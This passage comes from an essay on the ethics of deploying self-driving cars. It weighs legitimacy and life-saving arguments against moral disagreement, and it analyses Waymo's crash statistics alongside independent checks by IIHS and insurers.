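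Some philosophers dispute public reason itself. In *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, Andersson argues that two recent defences of it, one based on political autonomy and the other on political community, will often become reasons to oppose it in realistic circumstances. Political autonomy is also one of Brändle and Schmidt's two main reasons for adopting public reason, along with stability. A government that waited for everybody to accept public reason might therefore wait as long as one that waited for everybody to accept the same moral theory.

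The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks only for an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a particular result, and perhaps on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle (*Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, 1995). If they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. His example in *The Autonomy of Law in Law and Economics* (1997) is a speed limit, which can make perfect sense to both utilitarians and Kantians. They can vote for a limit of 20 miles an hour outside a school without discussing why.

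Sunstein also describes a law school that made good hiring decisions one candidate at a time, until a case required its members to agree about diversity in the abstract. They could not, and the school stopped working well. A transport minister who insisted on settling the ethics of crashing before licensing any cars could similarly turn a workable agreement about speed limits into a dispute about moral theory.

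Incompletely theorised agreements are less useful in unfamiliar cases. People who agreed on the school speed limit without discussing their reasons may have no shared view on whether a car may exceed it to get out of an ambulance's way. Judges can wait for a dispute to arise, but a car needs its instructions in advance. Regulators can add rules for ordinary driving as new situations come up, since the same manoeuvres happen thousands of times a day. They would have few crash dilemmas to learn from, and each might involve a death.

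### What legitimacy requires

The legitimacy argument is the strongest of the three arguments for agreeing first. Waymo's passenger numbers are not a good reply to it, because pedestrians bear some of the risk without having booked a ride.

Self-driving cars could also put people who drive for a living out of work. For *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues interviewed nine paid drivers, because earlier studies had mostly asked experts. Experts had described driving jobs as "unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy", but the drivers on the whole saw their work as good for themselves and for society. Nine people are too few to represent a profession, and most of the five who drove for Uber or Lyft were students earning extra money. Still, a government that consulted only experts would have heard that losing these jobs might be a good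 thing, without learning that these drivers valued their work.

But people can have a part in making a rule without agreeing with it. Those who vote against a speed limit still have to obey it, and most of them accept this. If everyone who disagreed with a driving rule could veto it, human drivers couldn't be allowed on the road either. So the legitimacy argument does not require a consensus on moral theory, or even on every driving rule. It requires a public authority to make the important choices and to give pedestrians and cyclists a say as well as passengers and companies. People also need enough information to judge the results, and a way to change the rules if they turn out badly.

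California may not make enough information public. Waymo has to give the state data about its service, but Hatlestad writes that the company redacts much of it as confidential, including where its cars stop away from the kerb and how long stoppages last. Waymo may have commercial reasons for this, but residents who think the cars are blocking their bus lane cannot use the data to check.

A fair procedure can still produce an unfair rule. A majority might vote to let cars drive faster through a neighbourhood where few voters live, and the people there could reasonably complain even if they had a vote. A legitimate procedure must therefore limit what the majority may do to everyone else. Those limits require an overlapping consensus, though it can be a thin one. People would have to agree that everybody's life counts and that no group should bear serious risks just for others' convenience,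 but they could still disagree about whether a car may ever steer at a bystander.

People can disagree about procedures too, as Robinson's seat belt example showed, so even this agreement will not be unanimous. It only has to be wide enough that most people who lose a decision accept the authority's right to make it. San Diego's transit board objected to adding more Waymo cars without local oversight, but it did not ask for a theory of crash ethics first. The state could provide that oversight while philosophers still disagree about the bystander on the pavement.

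## Does saving lives justify deployment despite disagreement?

A government that keeps self-driving cars off the road leaves the driving to humans, who kill people every day. If the cars are safer, waiting for moral agreement costs lives. The outcome-based argument turns this thought into a case for deployment:

1. Self-driving cars cause less death and injury than the driving they replace. (Factual)
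2. People will not agree about the ethics of the cars for many years, if ever. (Factual)
3. A government may allow a technology that reduces death and injury, even if people disagree about how it distributes the remaining harm. (Moral)
4. So a government may allow self-driving cars now.

Lundgren discusses a similar "safety argument", which Daniel Hicks has called perhaps the most widely cited argument for self-driving cars. Lundgren's version is more modest because being at least as safe as human drivers is only necessary for using the cars widely, whereas in the outcome-based argument being safer is sufficient. A car could meet Lundgren's condition and still be unacceptable because, for example, it puts cyclists in more danger.

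### What waiting costs

Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, roughly the American figure, and self-driving cars do a fifth of the driving. If every mile is equally dangerous, the drivers they replace would have caused 8,000 of those deaths. Cars that are 10% safer would cause 7,200, so 800 fewer people would die each year. Delaying deployment would lead to more deaths the safer the cars are and the longer the delay lasts.

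| Cars safer by | Fewer deaths a year | Lives lost to a 5-year delay | Lives lost to a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 90% | 7,200 | 36,000 | 144,000 |

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made this kind of estimate with a much more detailed model. Their report *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compares a policy of allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The model's inputs include how widely people adopt the cars, how the cars change the demand for travel, how safe they are at launch and later, and whether companies can upgrade them (Kalra and Groves, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, 2017).

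Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and cover 80% of American mileage after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, and the cars reach 80% of mileage in 30 years but save 580,000 lives by 2070. Launching early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and waiting never saved more in the long term.

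No such cars went on sale in 2020, so the totals are no longer useful as forecasts. The comparison between the policies still matters, but it depends on the early cars getting better. If one country launches cars that are 10% safer and never improve, while another waits ten years for cars that are 90% safer, the first will have saved 8,000 lives after ten years and the second none. But the second will then save 6,400 more lives each year than the first, so it will catch up 15 months later and then pull ahead. If the early cars instead improve steadily to 90% over the ten years, the first country will have saved 40,000 lives by the end of them, and the second will never catch up.

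Kalra and Groves expected cars to improve faster once they were in wide use, because the software learns from driving more miles in more conditions. Companies can also improve the software through simulation, and Lundgren cites a report that Waymo had driven "tens of billions" of simulated miles by 2020. But even if simulation improved the cars just as much, the country that waited would still have lost the 40,000 lives.

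RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said this had not influenced the report. It also put an interactive version of the model online so readers could change some of the assumptions.

Self-driving cars that are safer per mile could still kill more people if they led to more travel. *When human beings are like drunk robots* (Sparrow and Howard, 2017) mentions an estimate that total mileage could rise by up to 14% as older people, disabled people and people without licences began to use the cars. If the self-driving cars in the example covered 14% more miles than the drivers they replaced, and caused 10% fewer deaths per mile, they would cause about 8,200 deaths instead of 8,000. Whether that would be a bad result is partly a moral question, since many of the extra trips would be by people who could hardly get around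 before.

### The doctors' version

Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon, made a medical version of the argument in *The New York Times* in 2025. Researchers sometimes end a drug trial early because the drug works so well that, in Slotkin's words, "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo." He thinks Waymo's safety data should prompt a similar response, and that expanding the use of self-driving cars quickly is a public health imperative. Schneier quotes this passage in *AI vs. Human Drivers* but says the essay "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo."

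In New Hampshire Public Radio's interview *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin said that Waymo's data showed a reduction of more than 90% in the most serious types of crash. When the interviewer raised the self-driving cars that had illegally passed stopped school buses, Slotkin agreed that this was serious. But he pointed out that impatient human drivers do the same hundreds of thousands of times a year, and that their behavior can't be corrected with a software update.

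In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians, urging American governments to act on the evidence. According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026), Waymo employees wrote the study that the letter relies on. The signatories ask for standard federal reporting rules so that outsiders can compare companies. Slotkin told Axios that neither he nor Topol is being paid for their advocacy or has a financial interest in a self-driving car company.

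Whether Waymo's figures are reliable depends on the crash record. Even if they are, the comparison with a drug trial is imperfect. Patients in a trial have agreed to take part, and the side effects fall on the same people the drug is meant to help, whereas a self-driving car can injure a cyclist who never rides in one.

### If the cars are safer, is it wrong to drive?

The philosophers Sparrow and Howard argue that selling self-driving cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, and that once they are safer for third parties, human driving should be illegal. A person who drove would then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot." Sparrow and Howard expect governments to apply the ban to new cars first, since many people will want to keep driving the ones they own.

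Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, give a more detailed argument for a similar conclusion. They start from the principle that if two ways of reaching a goal are equally available and comparable in effectiveness and cost, nobody may choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk of death or injury. They think a slightly stronger version of this principle best explains why drunk driving is wrong. If self-driving cars become as available, cheap and useful as ordinary cars, and safer for other people, the principle rules out ordinary driving too. They compare a ban on new human-driven cars to compulsory vaccination, which also restricts people's choices to protect others.

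The comparison with drunk driving is less convincing when the difference in risk is small. Bhargava and Berkey suggest that even a 5% or 10% greater risk, imposed on a large population, is significant. By that standard, someone who buys a heavy car when a lighter one would do may also be acting wrongly. Most people don't think so, though they may be mistaken.

This argument is useful for deployment mainly because people who reject utilitarianism can accept it. It concerns what one person may do to another and doesn't add up deaths across the population. If self-driving cars were so much safer that people had a duty to switch to them, it would be odd for a government to forbid them because philosophers disagree about crash dilemmas.

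### When everyone's risk falls, and when it doesn't

The moral premise is easiest to accept when the cars make everyone safer. A utilitarian approves because fewer people die. A contractualist asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the policy, and it is hard to see who could, since keeping human drivers would leave everyone in more danger. Lundgren describes Sven Ove Hansson's view that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can sometimes override that right. On this view, people have a stronger complaint against human drivers than against the safer cars that replace them.

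Some people will still die in crashes that a human driver would have avoided, and their families may find no comfort in the statistics. But nobody can know beforehand who those people will be, so when the government makes its decision, the policy improves their chances of survival too.

The theories lead to different conclusions if some people's risk rises. A hypothetical country has 20 million people, all of whom walk and ride in cars, and one million of whom also cycle. Under Policy A, the government allows only cars that reduce deaths evenly. Under Policy B, it allows cars that protect their occupants very well but pass too close to cyclists.

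| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 600 | 540 | 400 |
| Pedestrians | 300 | 270 | 220 |
| Cyclists | 100 | 90 | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 750 |

The outcome-based argument supports both policies over human driving, and anyone who looks only at the total will prefer B, which saves 150 more lives a year than A. But B raises the average cyclist's yearly risk of death from 145 to 161 in a million, even counting the time cyclists spend walking and riding in cars, while lowering everyone else's from 45 to 31 in a million. Each cyclist therefore loses slightly more than each other person gains, and was in more danger to begin with. A contractualist who compares people one at a time will side with the cyclists and so prefer A.

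Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this problem risk transfer. They quote Goodall's remark that a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians "may not be acceptable". In their own, more extreme example, total deaths fall by half, but everyone the cars hurt is a child getting on or off a school bus, which hardly anyone would call a success.

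A supporter of deployment can reply that engineers should fix the cars. Suppose slower overtaking would reduce cyclists' deaths under Policy B to 90 but add ten deaths among occupants. The total would be 720, and every group would be safer than it was with human drivers. The utilitarian and the contractualist could both support that. They would have to choose between saving lives and treating cyclists fairly only if no such fix existed.

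It is also unclear which groups should count. Koopman and Widen mention road workers, children, people with mobility restrictions and people with darker skin, among others. In a 2023 commentary for Project Syndicate, Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse mention a study suggesting that self-driving cars were worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin, perhaps because developers had trained the software in places where most pedestrians were light-skinned. But regulators can't protect every possible group from every increase in risk. If they divided people finely enough, for instance into those who cross one junction at dusk, almost any software update would make some group worse off. So regulators need to decide which groups matter, and they can't do that from crash data alone.

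### Consent and responsibility

Pedestrians might object that they never agreed to share the road with self-driving cars. Sparrow and Howard think people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to impose risks on others who haven't consented. The objection applies at least as strongly to human drivers, since pedestrians never agreed to share the road with them either.

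The objector could reply that consent matters even when an action reduces people's risk. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if the operation would help. But the patient can refuse without stopping anyone else from having the operation, whereas if a pedestrian could refuse self-driving cars, the refusal would apply to everyone on the street. People therefore have to make this decision together, which is why the legitimacy argument requires a public authority that gives pedestrians a say.

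Consent matters more if the cars are not yet safer. Singer and Tse raise the possibility that deploying cars less safe than the average driver could be justified because it might save many more lives in the long run. In the example with 8,000 deaths, cars that were 10% more dangerous for five years would kill 4,000 extra people. If this helped engineers perfect the cars five years sooner, and the perfected cars were 90% safer, it would save 36,000 people later. A utilitarian might accept the trade. But the 4,000 would die for other people's benefit without having been asked. Medical researchers may not use patients this way, however valuable the results.

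Another objection is that nobody will answer for the deaths the cars cause, because a court can't punish software as it can a drunk driver. Sparrow and Howard reply that all the cars running the same software effectively have the same driver, so the engineering team behind it is ethically responsible for their crashes, even if it isn't legally responsible. Lundgren notes that two manufacturers had already said they would take responsibility for accidents. A government could require every company to do the same before licensing it.

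A good average doesn't excuse carelessness, though. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. A human who killed somebody this way would be negligent, even with a long record of safe driving. The victims' families would have a good claim against the company, and the government would have good reason to demand a repair. But that wouldn't by itself justify bringing back human drivers, who killed ten times as many pedestrians.

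### Which human driver?

Sparrow and Howard point out that a car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers, because a small percentage of drivers, who are young or reckless, cause most deaths. Suppose that 90 careful drivers each cause 5 deaths per billion miles, and 10 reckless drivers each cause 55. The average is 10. A car that causes 9 is 10% safer than the average, but 80% more dangerous than a careful driver.

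Sparrow and Howard suggest that a consequentialist would allow this car, while a Kantian might wait for one that is safer than most drivers, or even than the best. The Kantian would object to putting careful drivers at greater risk for other people's benefit. But this is a better objection to banning human driving than to allowing the cars, because careful drivers can keep driving unless it is banned.

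The number of lives saved also depends on who switches to the self-driving car. If the reckless drivers switch, their death rate falls from 55 to 9. If only the careful ones switch, theirs rises from 5 to 9, and more people die even though the car is safer than the average driver. A driverless taxi taking drinkers home from a bar at midnight may therefore save more lives than the same taxi taking a cautious commuter to work.

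Human drivers could become safer too. Lundgren cites figures attributing about a third of human errors in crashes to intoxication, 30% to speeding and 20% to distraction. Alcohol locks, speed limiters and systems that monitor the driver's attention could prevent many of these crashes, so Lundgren thinks it is fair to compare self-driving cars with future human driving. Koopman and Widen describe a related problem, which they call a risk subsidy. If a new self-driving car has automatic emergency braking and most of the older cars it is compared with don't, it might look safer because of its brakes, even though its software drives worse than a human would in the same car.

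The case for self-driving cars would be much weaker if governments could get the same benefit from better brakes and alcohol locks. But when Lundgren was writing, no country required alcohol locks in all new cars, although they had been on sale for decades. A government that rejects self-driving cars because alcohol locks would be better saves no lives by doing so unless it then requires the locks.

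### How safe do people want the cars to be?

Surveys suggest that a car slightly safer than the average driver would not satisfy many people. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), 499 people in China judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Some were asked about risks from human driving, and others about the same risks from self-driving cars. Their answers implied that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. About half of the respondents hoped for a risk around a hundredth of the current one.

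In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea and found a similar ratio of about 5.5 for fatal crashes. In a separate experiment with Chinese students, people accepted less risk from a self-driving taxi than from a human driver with the same safety record, mainly because they trusted it less.

But the Korean participants were also strict about human drivers. Half of them would accept a yearly risk of death from human driving of only about 1 in 100,000, while the real risk was about 8.5 in 100,000. A government that banned everything people called unacceptable in such a survey would have to ban ordinary cars too.

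Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed Americans about how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason may be that people overrate their own driving. The median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did. When Shariff and colleagues told some participants about this bias in a later experiment, those participants rated their own driving lower and became less demanding of human drivers, but not noticeably less demanding of self-driving cars.

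People can refuse to ride in a self-driving car without thinking the government should forbid it, just as they can decline a motorcycle ride without wanting motorcycles banned. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how quickly people will adopt the cars than of whether they reject the moral premise of the outcome-based argument.

Still, low trust can lead to more deaths. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the whole industry. She thought the best threshold was probably somewhere between slightly safer than average and nearly perfect. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, 73% of Americans in one poll said they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up from 63% a few months earlier. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a more recent survey in which 61%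 of American drivers said they would be afraid and 13% said they would trust the car.

The earlier example of the two countries gives a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose the first country's cars improve steadily, but after two years a notorious crash leads to a ban that lasts until year 15. The cars will have saved about 2,900 lives. The country that waited ten years for cars that are 90% safer will have saved 36,000 by year 15, about 33,000 more than the first country. Without the ban, the first country would have saved 40,000 more than the second. On these figures, waiting saves more lives on average only if the chance of a ban is above about 55%, and only if waiting removes that danger completely. A government could reduce the chance of a backlash with fewer lives lost to delay by starting with a few cars and publishing their crash records.

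### How widely do people share the moral premise?

Crash data alone can't show that it is morally acceptable for a government to allow self-driving cars. Someone could accept every figure in RAND's model and still think it wrong to let a company's software endanger people who never agreed to it. The outcome-based argument needs a moral premise to answer that objection, and the argument's support depends on how strong that premise is.

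The weakest useful version of the argument that saving lives justifies deployment is that a government may allow cars that reduce the risk to every major group of road users, as long as somebody is accountable for the crashes. Utilitarians, contractualists and most people who believe in a right against risk can accept this for their own reasons. Germany's ethics commission also made reducing overall harm a condition for licensing the cars. Koopman and Widen, who criticise the industry for relying on total risk, agree that the cars should be at least as safe overall as human drivers, but they don't think that is enough.

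Far fewer people would accept that a lower total number of deaths justifies deployment whatever happens to cyclists. Consequentialists can accept this, but they are a minority even among philosophers. The European Commission's experts rejected it when they asked that no category of road user face more risk. In surveys about crash dilemmas, the public prefers to save more lives, but respondents weren't asked about a policy that makes one group permanently less safe, so the results don't show that most people would accept one.

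A minister who wants to rely on the widely shared version therefore needs separate crash figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because the total could fall even if the figure for one of these groups rose.

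## What does the crash record show?

Waymo publishes separate crash figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, along with the number of miles its cars drive without a human driver. No federal rule requires companies to report their mileage, and Waymo's competitors release little or no mileage data. Most of the evidence on whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers therefore comes from one company's taxis in a few American cities.

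### How to compare a fleet with human drivers

A crash rate is crashes divided by miles driven, but making the human rate and the fleet's rate comparable takes some work. Waymo explains its method on its safety website. It counts only miles with nobody in the driver's seat, because a supervising human could prevent crashes and make the software look better. The crash counts come from reports that operators have had to file since 2021 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police reports and state estimates of mileage.

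The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on the same types of road and in the same counties as Waymo's cars. Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. After these adjustments, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing a San Francisco fleet with Phoenix drivers would make the fleet look far more dangerous than it is. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the state mileage figures are annual averages.

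Human drivers also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own. The benchmark therefore includes an estimated 100 injury crashes for every 68 in the police data. Waymo's latest figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, for both Waymos and human drivers. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to a federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Such crashes count towards Waymo's total, just as crashes involving blameless human drivers count towards the benchmark, so the company can't improve its figures by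 blaming other people. However, the comparison would leave out a crash in which a Waymo braked suddenly and two cars behind it swerved into each other, because nothing touched the Waymo.

Researchers can also go wrong by counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. They have had one crash in 200 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then collides with another car has had one crash in 100 miles. Its crash rate looks twice as high, even though all three cars crashed once per 100 miles. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles for both groups.

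### Waymo's figures

The main peer-reviewed study, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Compared with the human benchmarks, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than the benchmark in any of the eleven crash types studied.

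By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
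|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, which the car in front can do less to prevent than the car behind.

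The figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists show no trade-off like Policy B's, where cyclists became less safe. They come close to meeting the fairness condition that the European Commission's experts proposed. But that condition applies to each new model or update, and Waymo's figures combine every version of its software since driverless service began. The figures also don't count children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin separately, so they can't show whether the cars protect these pedestrians as well as others.

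### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and kept only real crashes on public roads with the software engaged, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. They thought such a report was at least possible for 22% of the crashes.

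Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, according to Smart Cities Dive, which makes it 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

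Waymo's overall crash rate beat the human rate by 35% in San Francisco, 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix, but in Austin it was 4% higher. The Austin result means little, because the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate for the four cities, a fleet would have about two crashes in that distance, so one crash more or fewer would change the result substantially.

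San Francisco is more puzzling, because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Some of the difference may come from the benchmark. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo compares itself mainly with drivers on the busy streets its cars use. The IIHS figure also includes crashes that injured nobody. Waymo does better in both comparisons, but the size of its advantage depends a good deal on which drivers it is compared with and which crashes are counted.

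Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million driverless miles and found nine claims for damage to other people's property and two for injuries. These figures were 88% and 92% below those for human drivers in the same areas, as Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Better brakes can't explain much of this, because the reductions were almost as large, 86% and 90%, when the researchers compared Waymo only with people driving recent models. The exact percentage for injuries is uncertain, though, because there were only two injury claims.

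*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of the rate, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. It uses 828 driverless-car incidents from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was only 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. If these made up 10% of human drivers' crashes, for example, they would make up about 2% to 5% of driverless cars' crashes. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share.

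The result for turns is relevant to Himmelreich's example of the left turn, because if driverless cars are much better than people at this turn, fewer passengers will need to go round the block. But the mix of crashes can't show by itself that the cars are better. They might make fewer such turns, or have so many other crashes that turning crashes become a smaller share. The result also depends on how accurately a language model sorted the crash descriptions, which Jang could test for single-vehicle crashes but not for turns. The result is more convincing alongside Waymo's figures, which show a large fall in the rate of intersection crashes.

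Jang also found that about 52% of the driverless cars' crashes happened with no passenger on board. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Part of Waymo's reduction in injuries may therefore be unrelated to good driving. Empty cars can't explain most of the reduction, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% below the benchmark.

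Empty cars also complicate comparisons of whole trips. If, hypothetically, half of Waymo's miles were driven empty, a passenger's journey would require twice as many miles as the same journey in a private car, and injury crashes per journey would be 64% lower instead of 82%. That is still a large improvement, and the adjustment would be smaller if the passenger would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi, since taxis also drive some miles empty.

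None of these checks is completely independent of the company, because Waymo supplies the mileage and the operators write the federal crash descriptions. But a company would find it hard to hide serious crashes, which usually involve the police, other drivers and hospitals. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, looked at 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

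### Have the cars reduced deaths?

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically reliable one. RAND's researchers, who worked out the necessary distance in 2016, used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars killed people at that rate, *r*, the chance that they would drive *n* miles without a death would be:

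P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers, this chance must be at most 5%:

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was about 4 million miles short of 275 million. It was driving over 4 million miles a week in March, according to Waymo (2026), so it probably reached 275 million in early July.

But those miles included a fatal crash. In January 2025, a human driver hit stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Hoodline (2025) describes it as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. A fleet that has had deaths must drive further than one without deaths before anyone can be 95% confident that it is no worse than human drivers.

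| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The San Francisco death may not belong in Waymo's count in full. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, and divides the total by the miles that all vehicles drove. Counting the whole death against one of several vehicles in the crash repeats the mistake of comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. But leaving the death out because the Waymo was blameless would unfairly favor Waymo, since the national rate includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers was blameless. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it isn't a close match for a taxi service on city streets.

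If the death does count, the record is encouraging but inconclusive. At the human rate, there would have been about three deaths in 271 million miles. But cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 21% chance of one death or none over that distance.

Large benefits are easier to demonstrate than small ones. If the cars caused 90% fewer deaths, they would have a 92% chance of no more than one death in 435 million miles, a distance Waymo could reach by about April 2027. If they caused only 20% fewer, they would probably need to drive around 5 billion miles before the difference became clear, which would take 24 years at 4 million miles a week.

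Until then, serious injuries are the best guide. Luck could not plausibly explain three serious crashes instead of 58, and cars that prevented so many serious injuries would probably prevent some deaths too. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But this was the company's own simulation, so it is weaker evidence than crashes on real roads.

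### New software, new cities and other companies

All these figures describe the past, and Waymo keeps changing its software. In the paper on insurance, Jang treats every release as a sudden change in the risk, because the mid-2024 software differed from the mid-2023 software. At Waymo's pace in March, a single version would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles without a death, and the company would have replaced it by then.

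There is no sign that Waymo's software has got worse. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes after 170 million miles and 95% fewer after 271 million, so the cars must have kept up their record over the last 100 million miles. But a future update could still make the software less safe.

Waymo's figures also cover only five areas, none of which gets much snow. But by November 2026 the company offered driverless rides in 15 areas, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Insurers have a formal method for deciding how much weight to give a city's own record and how much to give the average for all cities. When Jang applied a version of it to four of Waymo's cities, their own records received a weight of only 12% to 46%. A city that Waymo has just entered has no record of its own, so its government has to judge the cars by their record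 elsewhere.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't produce a separate crash rate for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. But this may not matter much, because even if careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 90% below theirs.

Much less is known about other companies. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and ten involving Amazon's Zoox. Without knowing how many miles the cars drove, nobody can tell whether those numbers are good or bad. About 35% of Cruise's crashes were reportable, compared with 18% to 19% for the others, but this could mean either that Cruise had more reportable crashes or that it had fewer minor ones.

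A single crash ended each of two other programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. We can't tell from either crash how safe the company's cars were on average, but neither company ever built up a record like Waymo's that could have reassured people.

The outcome-based argument depends on the factual premise that self-driving cars cause less death and injury than the driving they replace. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on ordinary streets in the five areas, and fairly strong evidence that this holds for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as separate groups. Waymo's cars probably also reduce deaths, but this is not yet proven. For Waymo's competitors, the premise rests on little more than the hope that their cars will turn out to be as safe as Waymo's.

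Extra travel wouldn't weaken the premise much. If mileage rose by 14%, as in the estimate Sparrow and Howard mention, and injury crashes per mile fell by 82%, the total number of injury crashes would still fall by about 80%.

### The California freeway restriction

Waymo's figures exclude freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them for a comparison. The company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, and within six months some of its cars had driven into construction zones.

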